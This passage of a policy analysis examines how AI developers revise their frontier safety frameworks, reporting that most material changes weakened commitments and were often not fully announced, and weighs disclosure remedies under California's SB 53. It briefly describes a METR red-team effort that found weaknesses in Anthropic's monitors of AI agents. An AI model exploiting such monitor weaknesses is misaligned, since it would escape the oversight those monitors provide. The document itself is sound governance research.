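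The new text was public each time, but a reader had to compare two long documents line by line to find the change, which most customers and officials won't do.

#### How much the figures can bear

The figures depend on how finely Zhu divided the frameworks. When he counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the share not fully announced fell from 64% to 49%. Deciding whether a change was announced or only partly announced also takes judgment. Zhu's review of disputed cases moved 84 changes from unmentioned to partly announced.

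Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. Zhu was the only human coder, and he also wrote the rules and settled the disagreements. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with him on which changes were material and in which direction they went. Agreement on whether companies had announced the changes was lower, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The models' estimates of the overall rates were a few points lower than his on the same sample. Two of the eight revisions with an account were to Anthropic's own policy, so coding by people with no connection to the company would be a useful check.

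Eight revisions are also too few to show which kind of account works best, and the study has no comparison with other industries. Companies may drop details from the changelogs of their privacy policies or safety manuals just as often.

### Other reasons to loosen a promise

The pattern fits selective disclosure, since companies announced improvements more readily than retreats. It does not show that fear of watchdogs or fines caused the retreats. The weakening began before California's law took effect. In revisions completed before January 2026, 78% of material changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. The share that companies did not fully announce was 60% before and 67% after, too small a difference to mean much with so few revisions.

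Competition is a plausible alternative explanation for these retreats. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, and DeepMind's lets it consider competitors' risks when deciding on a release. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. OpenAI listed its clause in its changelog, and Anthropic explained its decision at length, so the companies disclosed at least some of the most important retreats.

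Developers may also have learned that some early promises were impractical. They wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience testing for these dangers, and a company that finds a better test has good reason to drop a worse one. The revisions added 173 commitments, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. A framework can therefore become stricter overall while weakening on one point, and Zhu's count of changes doesn't measure overall strictness.

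Reorganizing documents explains less. When Zhu excluded all commitments that companies had moved from one document to another, weakenings still made up 75% of the changes. Such moves do occur, and companies did not fully announce six of the eight in revisions that came with an account of the changes.

The omissions may also be innocent, since people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind and may miss individual sentences that changed. Zhu points out that this would explain why the accounts are incomplete, but not why they are less complete about loosened rules. He thinks the difference better fits organizations that display their rules to outsiders and talk less about loosening them. He draws no conclusion about intent, and the writers may simply be proudest of what is new.

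### What to punish and what to protect

| Design | What becomes harder for a developer | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Itemized list of changes | Loosening a promise unnoticed | Loosen it openly, or promise little to begin with |
| Evaluators inside the company | Hiding a known failure, or pretending not to have tested | Limit what the evaluators see or publish |
| Protection for candid reports | Nothing; honesty becomes cheaper | Report small problems and keep quiet about large ones |
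| Required minimum tests | Claiming ignorance | Run only the required tests |

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. SB 53 requires only a justification, which can explain why a framework changed without identifying what changed. Anthropic has published marked-up copies, showing every edit, for five of its revisions. In the one that Zhu checked, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history did not fully announce two of them. But Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, and its account of that revision did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes. An itemized list would take a company almost no effort to prepare. The requirement would penalize companies only for hiding changes, so it would not stop them from writing vaguer promises.

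Evaluators who work inside a developer could find out what it knew when it made a statement. They could also confirm that a developer had no result to report, so that others could tell it apart from one hiding a failure.

Charnock and colleagues describe two trials. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The investigators could not query the model involved or see some of the relevant data directly. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators.

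The value of these visits depends on who controls the report. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and the evaluators would indicate whether the removals affected their conclusions. Without such terms, a developer could host evaluators and still disclose selectively, publishing only the favorable findings under the evaluators' names.

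#### Making candor safer

Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. The Midas Project's February accusation against OpenAI, for example, was based on the company's own rating of its model. Arnold and Llerena also warn that companies have a reason to do less assessment if they must report only on risks they have assessed and the law sets no minimum for assessment. They suggest protecting confidential information, setting minimum requirements, and letting companies anonymize and combine some reports.

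California's act already offers some protection by exempting incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law. It also forbids developers from punishing employees who handle safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which shaped the act, recommended legal protection, or a safe harbor, for outsiders who test models. That would help watchdogs, but it would not protect a developer that admits its own failures.

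Unlike the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, the act doesn't reduce fines for developers that report themselves. A reduction would do little at current penalty levels. If the attorney general pursued one violation in 20, a developer that kept quiet would expect to pay at most $50,000 per violation, so the reduced fine would have to be even lower to encourage self-reporting. Developers would have reason to report themselves only if the state offered near-immunity or caught far more violations. Near-immunity would make sense for failures that a company finds and fixes, but it would also excuse careless failures.

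### What would test the predictions

Surveys of customers and officials could show how much outsiders trusted each developer before scrutiny rose. Published system cards show only the tests a developer chose to describe, but evaluators inside companies and auditors in Illinois could show which tests the developer ran, at least in their full reports.

Researchers could use Zhu's collection of frameworks to measure a shift towards vaguer promises if they also counted the numbers, deadlines and named tests in each version. If fear of penalties is the cause, precise commitments should disappear faster at developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold than at those below it, and mostly after the law passed. If competition is the cause, developers should loosen their commitments after rivals' releases. If learning is the cause, developers should replace each test they discard. Only the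 audit model predicts that trusted and distrusted developers will respond in opposite ways.

Only seven developers have revised a framework under a new version label, which is too few for statistics alone to settle the matter, so each case will need close reading. The summaries of internal risks that developers send to California would help, but the law restricts them to officials who need to see them. From January 2027 the state must publish annual reports on the incidents and whistleblower complaints it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymized and combined, so it will be hard to match to any company's reputation.
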